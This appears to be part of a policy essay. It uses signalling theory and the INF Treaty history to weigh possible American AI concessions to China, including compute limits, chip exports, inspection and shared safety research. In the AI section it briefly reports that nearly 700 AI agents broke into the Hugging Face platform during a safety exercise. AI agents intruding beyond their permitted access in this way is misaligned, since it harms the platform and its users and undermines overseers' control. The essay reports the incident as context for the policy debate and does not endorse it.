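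In Kydd's model, the safety of such a step is a drawback, because a hostile government can safely take it too. But Osgood wanted to reduce the fear that distorted each side's view of the other, and he did not expect the first step to prove anything by itself. The later, riskier steps could supply the evidence that Kydd's model requires. The two men disagree mainly about where to start, and a very suspicious observer would probably need more than Osgood's first step to be convinced.

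Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in August 1985 was close to what Osgood proposed. It was unilateral and easy to reverse, and Gorbachev ended it after eighteen months in which the United States kept testing. The INF concessions fit Osgood's plan less well, because he would have kept the risks small until Washington responded, whereas Gorbachev offered more after getting very little back. Richard Bitzinger's *Gorbachev and GRIT* asks whether arms control succeeded because of the Soviet leader's unilateral actions or in spite of them. The INF talks needed both unilateral action and bargaining to succeed, since delinking was a unilateral step but the global double zero was part of an exchange.

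Wheeler and colleagues think that Washington did respond, in a limited way, by not exploiting Soviet concessions. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later recalled that the administration followed three rules: it would not try to undermine the Soviet system, it would keep negotiating on arms despite other quarrels, and it would not boast about Soviet concessions. This restraint may have helped Gorbachev to continue. But the claim that Washington took no advantage of him is hard to reconcile with Reagan's decision in the spring of 1987 that SDI testing could move to the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty.

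Robert Jervis, another political scientist, focused more on what observers find believable. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), he distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture that a deceiver can make as easily as an honest person. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that an index is behaviour that seems too costly, or too closely tied to the actor's nature, to fake. Kydd's "costly signal" is therefore closer to Jervis's index than to his signal.

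Jervis's distinction helps explain why many Americans looked beyond missiles when they judged Soviet intentions. Gates wanted to know whether the Communist Party governed differently, and Reagan kept asking about political prisoners and Afghanistan. Unlike arms cuts, domestic reforms such as releasing Sakharov from exile did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack if Washington gave nothing in return. A trustworthy government could therefore make large reforms at home without the risk that limits the first step in Kydd's model.

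An index persuades only people who accept the connection it depends on. The Heritage Foundation in effect attacked that connection with its comparison to Khrushchev, who had relaxed controls at home and still sent missiles to Cuba.

### The strength of the side that concedes

A concession usually reveals less when it comes from a weak state. According to Yoder and Haynes, this is one of the main arguments of offensive realists, who believe states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. When exploiting others is difficult, even a hostile state will cooperate and wait for a better opportunity. A strong hostile state has more to gain by pressing its advantage immediately, so restraint from a strong state is better evidence of good intentions. But a strong state can also give up things it has little use for, so an observer has to compare the concession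 with what the state could have gained by refusing, not just with the size of its arsenal.

It also matters whether the state expects to grow stronger or weaker. A hostile government that expects to recover has good reason to be accommodating for a few years, which is what Gates thought Moscow was doing. If it expects to keep declining, it has reason to use its strength while it still can, so restraint is more surprising. What the INF cuts showed about Soviet intentions therefore depended partly on the economic outlook and on what Soviet leaders believed about it. Yoder and Haynes note that credible reassurance is possible in principle in formal models of shifting power, even in the hardest cases.

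The Soviet Union was in economic trouble, but it led in land-based missiles and had the larger armies in Europe. Economic strain convincingly explains concessions that save money, but the INF cuts saved little. The 0.8 in the example above is therefore too high if Moscow only wanted to spend less on existing missiles, but more reasonable if it wanted to avoid a new arms race. Large cuts to the Soviet tank armies would have been stronger evidence of good intentions, even though they would have saved more money, because they would have deprived a hostile Moscow of its best means of attacking or intimidating Western Europe.

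The same reasoning applies to the United States. It led in most of the technology for missile defence, and a hostile American government that wanted a first-strike capability would have been very reluctant to limit SDI. Moscow would therefore have learned a good deal if Reagan had accepted limits, but it learned much less from his refusal, because a president who sincerely hoped to make nuclear missiles useless would also have refused.

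### Whether observers reason this way

Offensive realists could reply that real leaders do not revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Yoder and Haynes think offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, because a rational leader cannot ignore a credible signal, but may still describe how people behave. In their laboratory version of Kydd's game, costly cooperation increased trust, though by less than the model predicted.

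The officials who ran Reagan's Soviet policy in his first term were an extreme case. Wheeler and colleagues write that these officials assumed Moscow would cheat because of its ideology, and interpreted even a record of compliance as a disguise for violations. In the terms of the example, they thought a hostile Moscow was almost certain to do whatever a trustworthy one would do, so no Soviet action could have changed their minds. Yet they were not breaking Bayes' rule, which covers how to combine estimates but not where to get them, so lasting distrust does not prove bad reasoning.

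An official's judgment that a hostile government would have made a concession anyway is more suspicious if the official reached it only after the concession. The zero option allows a rough check, because many people in Washington predicted in 1981 that Moscow would refuse it. By 1987, the Pershing IIs in Germany gave them one good reason to think a hostile Moscow was more likely to accept. But they had expected any Soviet leader to refuse, trustworthy or not. The failure of that forecast could show that something important had changed, but they had never said which kind of leader would be more likely to accept.

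## Case comparisons and experiments: how rivals interpret concessions

Officials seldom said in advance what would change their minds, so scholars have had to infer this from the reasons officials gave afterwards. Keren Yarhi-Milo, then a political scientist at Princeton, did so in a 2013 article using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. She compared how the Carter administration judged Soviet intentions from 1977 to 1980, how Reagan's second administration judged them from 1985 to 1988, and how the British government judged Nazi Germany's from 1934 to 1939.

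### What leaders and intelligence agencies noticed

Yarhi-Milo sorted each official's view of the adversary into one of three categories. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, an opportunistic one would like to but holds back when the likely losses look high, and a status quo state wants only to keep its position. She then looked at when these views changed and the reasons officials gave. Officials who judged intentions by weapons should have felt reassured only once the INF Treaty reduced Soviet forces, whereas the signing itself should have reassured those who judged by conduct that required sacrifice.

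Her own hypothesis was that people pay attention selectively. Leaders trust what they have seen for themselves and what fits their theory of the adversary, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's arsenal.

Reagan considered the Soviet Union expansionist until mid-1987. Yarhi-Milo treats Gorbachev's acceptance of the American INF proposal as a major reason Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider that year. But she finds that they became convinced that Soviet aims had changed only in the spring of 1988, when Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, term limits and independent courts.

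Reagan also relied on evidence that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He often cited his impressions from their four summits. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them began to receive exit permits. In Kydd's model, these gestures should have counted for almost nothing, because a hostile leader could easily have made them.

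In 1990 Weinberger wrote that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the treaty Reagan wanted, but that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs".

Yarhi-Milo considers several reasons why Weinberger did not change his mind. He may have ignored whatever contradicted his beliefs, he met Soviet leaders much less often than Reagan and Shultz did, and he thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism mattered more than any of his concessions. Reagan's views were closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's at the start of his second term, so a hawkish starting point cannot alone explain why Reagan changed and Weinberger did not. One obvious difference is that Reagan met Gorbachev at the summits, but Reagan had also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before then. The evidence on Weinberger is thin because his private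 papers were still classified, which left Yarhi-Milo with memoirs and interviews, and because Weinberger left office before most of the larger Soviet steps.

The intelligence agencies changed their view of Soviet aims later than Reagan did. Yarhi-Milo read the National Intelligence Estimates, which recorded the agencies' coordinated assessments and minority views, and found no such change until mid-1989. An estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. The agencies thought the INF Treaty had not reduced Moscow's ability to wage a nuclear war, which was reasonable given how many other missiles it had. But their reasoning was partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then inferred intentions from those forces.

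Yarhi-Milo's account of the intelligence agencies only loosely fits Gates's memorandum of November 1987, which she cites as part of the intelligence record. Gates based his argument at least as much on the Communist Party's aims and the state of the Soviet economy as on weapons.

The British case shows that personal impressions can badly mislead. Neville Chamberlain relied heavily on reports from Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin. On 9 March 1939 Henderson wrote that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. Six days later, German troops marched into Prague. The British military chiefs, who judged Germany by its armaments, were also wrong. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready for war before January 1942.

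Jimmy Carter's experience was similar. He believed he had reached an understanding with Leonid Brezhnev at their June 1979 summit, and he took the invasion of Afghanistan that December partly as a personal betrayal. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as an aberration with mainly defensive motives.

Yarhi-Milo does not ask which observers were right, because that would require knowing what the adversary's leaders intended. Her study helps explain why Reagan and Weinberger disagreed about the treaty. It gives no reason to think Reagan's method was sound, even though most historians now think he reached the better conclusion.

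### Soviet reform as evidence

Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, tried to identify why leading officials under Reagan and George H. W. Bush revised their view of the Soviet threat. He compared when they did so with when Soviet power, foreign policy, and domestic ideology and institutions changed. In a passage Yarhi-Milo quotes, he concludes that most American leaders doubted Gorbachev's commitment to liberalism until he proposed "major democratic institutional changes". Greater tolerance and more respect for human rights had not been enough. If Haas is right, scrapping missiles, however many, would not have convinced these officials of that commitment.

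The dates do little to show which Soviet step may have changed Reagan's view of the Soviet Union, because so much happened at once. In the second half of May 1988, the first Soviet troops left Afghanistan, the Soviet Communist Party published its proposals for political reform, and the Senate approved the INF Treaty. Reagan took back the phrase "evil empire" on May 31, and the treaty entered into force the next day. Officials' statements about their reasons are therefore better evidence than the timing. Jack Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow, called the reform proposals "nothing short of revolutionary" for the Soviet Union, though he wrote this in a memoir published in 2004.

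Domestic reform could also have persuaded Americans earlier than arms cuts did, because Gorbachev could begin it with less fear that the United States would exploit it. A government that frees dissidents or relaxes censorship gets most of the benefits, such as less corruption and better information about its own economy, no matter how its rival responds.

The payoffs used earlier for Kydd's model illustrate the difference. Suppose that when the rival's response does not matter, a reform is worth 2 to a trustworthy government and doing nothing is worth 1. If the response matters completely and the rival is hostile, the reform is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. When half of the value depends on the hostile rival's response, both options are worth 0.5. When less than half does, the trustworthy government should go ahead with the reform even if the rival is certain to exploit it. It also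 no longer has to find a first step of exactly the right size.

But a rival will learn something from the reform only if governments that want such reforms also tend to want cooperation abroad. Many American officials doubted that this was true of the Soviet Union. Gates saw successful economic reform as a reason for more concern.

Domestic reforms can reassure another state even when they are not liberal. When Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent. His government then suppressed Communists and imposed economic reforms by authoritarian means, while Washington waited before committing itself. By October the American embassy was encouraged, and Park visited the White House before the end of the year. He had reassured the Americans by showing that he shared their main aim. However, South Korea was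 a client that needed American support, so the case is weak evidence of how rivals judge each other.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue more broadly that what leaders do at home can influence their international reputations, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. This supports the idea that foreign governments pay attention to domestic decisions, but those decisions can also give a leader a reputation for toughness. A leader who crushes protests may seem more willing to fight, which could alarm foreign governments.

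### Concessions that endanger the leader who makes them

Reform at home may be safer for the state, but it can be dangerous for the leader. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation at Boston College, Bowen (2021) argues that this danger convinces rivals. In his view, policymakers look at whether a foreign leader has risked his own position by acting against powerful groups such as the military. A leader who has done so cannot easily shift the consequences of failure onto the population. If observers see no such risk, Bowen expects them to disbelieve the concession even when it requires a large sacrifice from the state.

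He tests this on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and codes whether American policymakers assessed each one correctly. He finds that they assessed five correctly: the two SALT negotiations on strategic weapons, the Soviet troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, and the Helsinki agreement of 1975. He finds that they misjudged the Soviet disarmament proposals of 10 May 1955, the Austrian State Treaty of the same year, the troop cut of 1956, and the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972. Both groups include troop cuts and diplomatic agreements, so they do not divide neatly by type of concession.

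To call an assessment correct, Bowen has to judge what Soviet leaders actually intended, which Yarhi-Milo avoided doing. That judgment is easier decades later, with Soviet records available, but those records are incomplete. A correct assessment can also be a distrustful one. All nine cases involve the same two countries, so they cannot show whether leaders elsewhere look for the same signs.

The INF Treaty is not among the nine cases, but Bowen's argument may explain why giving up the Oka earned Gorbachev so little credit in Washington. The concession angered his officers, which is the kind of risk Bowen has in mind, but they mostly protested in private. The troop cut that Gorbachev announced in December 1988 was public and unilateral, and it reduced the forces that West Europeans feared most. Bowen codes the American assessment of the cut as correct, while Yarhi-Milo found that the intelligence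 estimates changed only the following year. These findings are compatible because Bowen studies policymakers, and Yarhi-Milo separates political leaders from the intelligence agencies.

Bowen also gives an example of the small signs officials may use to judge a rival's intentions. In March 1972, Richard Nixon and his chief arms negotiator were trying to tell whether the Soviet delegation in the SALT talks was serious. The negotiator reported that the Russians were keeping more normal hours and drinking less.

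### Whether trust or inspection came first

At the signing of the INF Treaty, Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". Wheeler and colleagues point out that the proverb leaves unclear how trust and verification are connected. On one view, inspection replaces trust, so the less two governments trust each other, the more inspection they need. The Obama administration defended its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran this way, saying that it rested on verification, not trust.

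Wheeler and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that a government will let foreign inspectors in only if it already expects the other side not to exploit what the inspectors learn. In their account, Gorbachev came to trust Reagan, which made intrusive inspection possible. They do not think trust was enough, because both leaders still needed strict inspection to win over suspicious colleagues.

Their definition of trust makes the argument hard to test. They treat willingness to accept vulnerability as the main sign of trust, so Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors would itself show that he trusted Reagan. A fair test needs separate evidence of what he thought of the Americans before each decision. The table lists that evidence, mostly from Wheeler and colleagues, alongside the Soviet position on inspection.

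| Date | Gorbachev's view of the Americans | Soviet position on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Thinks after the Geneva summit that he can work with Reagan | No major change yet |
| Early 1986 | Disappointed by the American response to his plan to abolish nuclear weapons | No major change yet |
| Spring 1986, after the Chernobyl accident | Looking for more evidence that Reagan could be a partner | Tells his negotiator in Stockholm to accept on-site inspection of military exercises |
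| October 1986 | Comes to see Reagan as a partner at Reykjavik | Agrees in principle to intrusive inspection of missiles |
| April 1987 | Complains that Shultz has brought nothing new | Offers more inspection than Washington will accept |

The order of events supports only a weak version of Wheeler and colleagues' argument. The Geneva summit came before the Stockholm decision to accept inspectors at military exercises, so some trust may have helped. But their main emphasis is on the change in Gorbachev's view of Reagan at Reykjavik, which came months after that decision. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether Gorbachev would have accepted inspectors without meeting Reagan at Geneva. The Chernobyl accident is another possible cause, because it strengthened his belief that the old habits of secrecy had to end.

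April 1987 is harder for them to explain. Gorbachev told the Politburo that Shultz was "too closely connected to the military-industrial complex", yet he did not withdraw the offer of inspection, and in June Moscow agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites. He may still have trusted Reagan while being annoyed with Shultz. His memoirs do not resolve this, because in them he called the April meeting a "milestone" and praised Shultz's desire for dialogue.

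The view that inspection replaces trust fits the American side better. Washington demanded inspection because it expected cheating, and many senators voted for the treaty without trusting Moscow. But this view implies that American demands should have fallen only as trust grew. Allan Krass, a specialist in verification, warned in 1985 that if Americans assumed Moscow would always cheat, they would keep demanding more inspection. In 1987 they demanded less, mainly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories rather than because of trust or distrust.

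These two views therefore mostly explain different decisions. Distrust explains why Washington asked for inspectors, and modest trust may help explain why Moscow admitted them. Even without trust, Moscow had a reason to admit them, because it wanted the Pershing IIs removed and a treaty without inspection had little chance of getting through the Senate.

Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, goes further in crediting trust, writing that the missiles would never have left Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. He cites Wheeler and colleagues here, so his agreement adds little independent support. His account of earlier decades is more useful because it shows how a weak state can frighten its rival. In the 1960s Soviet planners doubted that their forces could survive an American attack and retaliate, so they planned to strike first if war seemed imminent. Americans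 took these plans as a sign of aggressive aims. Evidence of Soviet weakness could therefore have made Moscow seem more dangerous in 1987, but many Americans took it as a reason to expect further concessions.

### What experiments and single cases can show

Experimenters, unlike historians, can show people the same concession while changing one fact about the government that made it. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game, costly cooperation raised trust. The archival evidence seems to conflict with this result, since the same Soviet concessions contributed to a large change in Reagan's view but did not change Weinberger's.

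The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because experimenters usually report averages. If half the participants are fully persuaded and the other half not at all, the average is the same as if everyone had been half persuaded. The difference would matter to an INF negotiator, since a few officials who can't be persuaded can block an agreement if they hold the right posts. To distinguish the two cases, experimenters would have to measure participants' views of the rival beforehand and report results for hawks and doves separately.

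Laboratory games also leave out much of what mattered in 1987. Players can see what the other side loses from each choice, whereas American and Soviet officials disagreed about whether the Oka's range brought it under the treaty. Players also haven't been hostile to each other for decades or built careers on a particular view of the opponent. Yarhi-Milo's archival work suggests these differences are important, because officials often disagreed about whether an action was a meaningful signal before they disagreed about what it meant.

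A survey experiment could test the weakness reading more directly. Researchers could describe a cut like the one in the INF Treaty to two random groups and tell only one that the rival's economy was failing. The difference in trust would show how much apparent weakness reduces the credit a government gets for a concession. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, someone following Bayes' rule would have 56 per cent trust in a rival with a sound economy and 33 per cent in one under strain. A larger gap would suggest that people discount a weak rival's concessions too heavily, but only if the researchers had also asked how likely respondents thought a hostile government was to make the cut. Researchers could also ask whether respondents now favoured more pressure.

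Even a clear result from an experiment on the public would not show how officials behave. Participants read a paragraph about a foreign government, while Shultz spent many hours with Shevardnadze and had to defend his judgment to the president. An experiment with serving or former officials would come closer, but it could not reproduce a series of summits.

A single case can disprove a general rule. The INF Treaty shows that a concession that requires a large sacrifice does not persuade everyone, since Weinberger and Gates kept their views. It also shows that a leader can change his mind about a rival within a few years, as Reagan did after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. But one case cannot show how often either outcome occurs, or which of several simultaneous events caused it.

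Scholars sometimes use counterfactuals to supply the missing comparison. Wheeler and colleagues report that Richard Ned Lebow and George Breslauer found it hard to imagine a similar easing of tension if the Politburo had chosen Viktor Grishin, one of Gorbachev's main rivals, as leader in 1985. This is a plausible argument that Gorbachev's own beliefs mattered, because Grishin would have inherited the same failing economy. But it rests on a guess about how Grishin would have governed, and he might have found the Pershing IIs just as good a reason to negotiate.

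## Artificial intelligence: what the leading side could concede

In 1987 the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States and cut more, but it was much poorer, and its failing economy could explain its concessions. Beijing could hardly explain an American offer to limit artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. The United States leads China in the most advanced AI models, and by far more in the computing power needed to build them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

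Restraint by a strong state is usually better evidence of good intentions than restraint by a weak one, so an American concession ought to count for more than a Soviet one did. But a strong state can have other selfish reasons to hold back. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. Even a hostile government would slow AI development if it feared its own country's systems, so Beijing could discount an American slowdown much as Washington discounted Soviet cuts that it attributed to economic strain.

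A leader can also propose limits in order to stay ahead. The INF cuts removed the Soviet lead in missiles because both sides ended at the same level. But if the United States and China both slowed AI development to the same rate, the United States would still be ahead, and an American government hostile to China might find that bargain very attractive.

SDI is probably a closer precedent for AI than the missiles are. The United States led in most of the technology for missile defence, and the Soviet Union feared how it would use that lead. At Reykjavik Reagan offered to put off deployment for ten years, but he refused Gorbachev's demand to confine SDI to the laboratory. Gorbachev turned the offer down, which suggests that delaying deployment may not reassure a rival if the leading side keeps developing the technology.

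### The size of the American lead

80,000 Hours estimates that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as the best American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has spoken of six to nine months. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

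The gap can change quickly. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

American companies have 16 times the computing power of their Chinese competitors but are only half a year ahead. ChinaTalk's explanation is that Chinese companies save effort by following closely. They train on the output of American models (a technique known as distillation), copy methods that American companies have already proved, and use some smuggled American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, so following closely removes about half of the potential American lead.

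These figures are much less exact than a count of missiles. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, meaning the most advanced capability anyone has reached. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the leading side is ahead in. An American model might solve the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese systems ran in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The two governments would have to decide what to count before they could agree on equal limits.

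### Offers and reactions in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal for American restraint, though he could commit only his own company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Amodei wants companies to slow the improvement of their models, but not stop it, so that safety work can keep up. First, each company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its work, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

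Amodei's terms for China are strict. As Bauschard summarises them, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because any further delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so these terms would also suit its business, and Chinese readers probably noticed this.

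Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, and that OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ModelTalk, he called the whole thing a conspiracy.

The Chinese reaction was mostly hostile. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto). Around the same time, a DeepSeek researcher named Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post that spread widely in China. He said he had no choice but to join the race, since other companies would build the same systems if he held back. He also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting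 the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found the online response to the post overwhelmingly supportive. It warns that Chinese researchers, who know the American AI community better than most of their compatriots do, are starting to see only anti-Chinese ideology in it.

This is the tactical reading with the roles reversed. Americans who shared Gates's view of Gorbachev expected Moscow to use a treaty to recover its strength, and the Global Times expected Washington to use safety rules to keep China down. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead. But he also argues that companies should use part of that lead to work on safety, which a plan meant only to hold China back would not require. Some Chinese experts responded more calmly to his ideas. A research centre at Fudan University published a sober account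 of an earlier policy essay in which he argued that legislation was moving too slowly for the technology.

Meanwhile, the two governments were discussing much smaller steps. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, they announced that the dialogue would next meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The name caused some difficulty too. Trump's officials call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and he wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes.

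The incident channel will need much preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation in New York, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China was near enough to the American frontier to believe it could catch up.

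Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But the pledge appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Chinese version is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of weapons.

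Trump's position had softened a little by then. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and repeated that whoever won would win. Neither government has offered to limit what its companies build.

### Five possible concessions

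The United States could go further in several ways. The table sets out five, with a judgement on how each would look from Beijing.

| Concession | Cost to the United States | Could China check it? | Could Washington reverse it? | Would a hostile leader offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the largest training runs | Part of its lead | Only with inspection | Within days | Possibly, to freeze its lead |
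| Easier chip exports | High and lasting | Yes | Only for future sales | Rarely |
| Inspection of data centres | Risk to secrets | Yes | Yes, except for what inspectors had learned | Probably not |
| Shared safety research | Low | Partly | Only for future research | Yes |
| Pledge not to seek decisive advantage | Almost none | No | At once | Usually |

Companies train an AI model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. A limit on training runs would cap the total computation in any one run. Because China has far fewer chips than the United States, a common limit near the present American maximum would at first constrain mainly American companies.

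The loss may be smaller than it sounds. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took. If, as a simplification, every doubling adds one equal step, then sixteen times China's computing power is a lead of four steps, and American companies that gave up half their chips would still lead by three. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

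A limit on computation is a poor substitute for a limit on capability. Engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so models could still improve each year even if everyone kept to the limit. A company that had already trained a very capable model in secret would also give up less than its rivals believed.

American companies could instead keep training new models but delay releasing them. ChinaTalk reckons this might preserve the American lead or even widen it. If following American companies saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. A delay might well make the models safer, but Beijing would have little reason to count it as a concession.

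The United States could allow more chip sales to China. Chinese officials could check this concession more easily than any other, because their companies would either receive the chips or not. Washington already licenses some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 processors. It could stop further sales overnight, but it could not recall delivered chips, which would stay useful for years.

Easing exports would give up part of the largest American advantage, so a hostile leader would seldom offer it. He might still do so to help American companies make money or to keep China dependent on American suppliers. Beijing would therefore learn more from sales that Washington allowed over the objections of its security officials than from sales that Nvidia had lobbied for.

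How much Washington would give up by dropping its export controls depends on whether they work. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has argued that they have failed (*Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously*, The Wire China, 2026). If he is right, Washington would lose little by dropping them, but for the same reason the concession should not impress Beijing much. The United States has an estimated 16 times China's computing power, which suggests that the controls still have some effect, although American companies also have much more money to spend on chips.

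A training limit would mean little unless each side could inspect the other's data centres. In a public statement, more than twelve hundred AI company employees asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which attacks the statement, argues that such inspection is impossible because AI gives off no gases for satellites to detect and inspectors could never check companies across a country as large and closed as China. It concludes that an agreement would slow only the United States.

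This objection is too sweeping. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and need visible cooling equipment, so they are harder to hide than an SS-20 in a barn. The Soviet Union was also large and closed, yet it admitted inspectors to its missile bases. But satellites cannot show what the chips inside a building are computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could find that out without exposing secrets. It describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features in the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. But engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices, so a treaty signed now would have to depend mostly on people and on counting chips.

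Inspectors could count advanced AI chips at the factory, much as they monitored missiles under the INF Treaty. At Votkinsk, American inspectors watched a factory gate because every SS-20 had to pass through it. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors there could record each new chip and later check that it was where its owner said it was. These inspections would miss chips already in use, and they could not find a finished AI model, since a company can copy one onto ordinary storage drives.

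Washington's main concession would be on secrecy. In 1987 American officials gave up inspections on demand to keep Soviet inspectors out of private plants. AI companies have even more to protect, because a visitor who copied a model would have most of what the company had paid to develop. Amodei's embedded evaluators avoid this problem, since they work for independent American organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. But Beijing has no particular reason to believe an American organisation's report that an American company is behaving well. The two governments could form joint teams, or start by exchanging their own evaluators' findings.

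As in the Soviet case, an offer to admit inspectors would be good evidence of compliance but weaker evidence of wider aims.

The United States and China could share safety research on how to test models and keep them under control. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing carries some risk, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a test for dangerous knowledge can show people where to look for it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) weighed these risks and found verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable subjects.

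Chinese scientists could test any research the Americans shared, but they could not tell what the Americans had held back. Even a hostile American government would share some research, because an accident with a Chinese system could harm Americans. Sharing would therefore build little trust directly, but it would make accidents less likely. Work on verification would also make the harder concessions possible later, which is roughly what Osgood hoped small first steps would do.

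Washington could pledge not to seek a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could disarm China or dictate terms to it. Of the possible concessions, this one most directly addresses what Beijing is likely to fear, but it is also the least believable, because nobody can verify intentions and a president could quickly abandon the pledge.

Refusing to make the pledge could do more harm than making it would do good. Suppose China puts the chance that the United States is trustworthy at 30 per cent, and that a trustworthy American government would make the pledge 95 per cent of the time and a hostile one 80 per cent. (These numbers are invented, like those used earlier.) By Bayes' rule, the pledge would raise China's trust only to about 34 per cent, but a refusal would cut it to about 10 per cent. Trump's remark about winning and Bessent's that "we must stay ahead" may therefore do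 more harm than either man supposes, though Beijing may allow for the fact that they were speaking partly to American voters.

### An equal end point without a stockpile

The INF Treaty could require zero missiles because both governments could destroy theirs. AI has no stockpile that can be eliminated this way. A company can delete a model, but its engineers will remember how they built it, and the chips that train a dangerous model also run ordinary commercial services.

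If equality meant equal numbers of chips, the United States would have to give up about 94 per cent of its computing power to match China's present level. The unequal Soviet cuts covered only a small part of the Soviet arsenal. No American government is likely to accept a comparable cut in technology on which much of the country's economy depends. The alternative is to let China build up to an agreed level, as NATO once proposed to do with its own missiles, but that would require ending chip controls.

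A common limit on training runs looks more practical. Both countries could train models up to the same size, and the United States would keep its extra chips for other uses. But if the agreement broke down, American companies could return to larger runs at once, while Chinese companies might not have enough chips to match them. Soviet critics could have raised a similar objection if the INF Treaty had let the Americans keep their Pershing IIs in storage.

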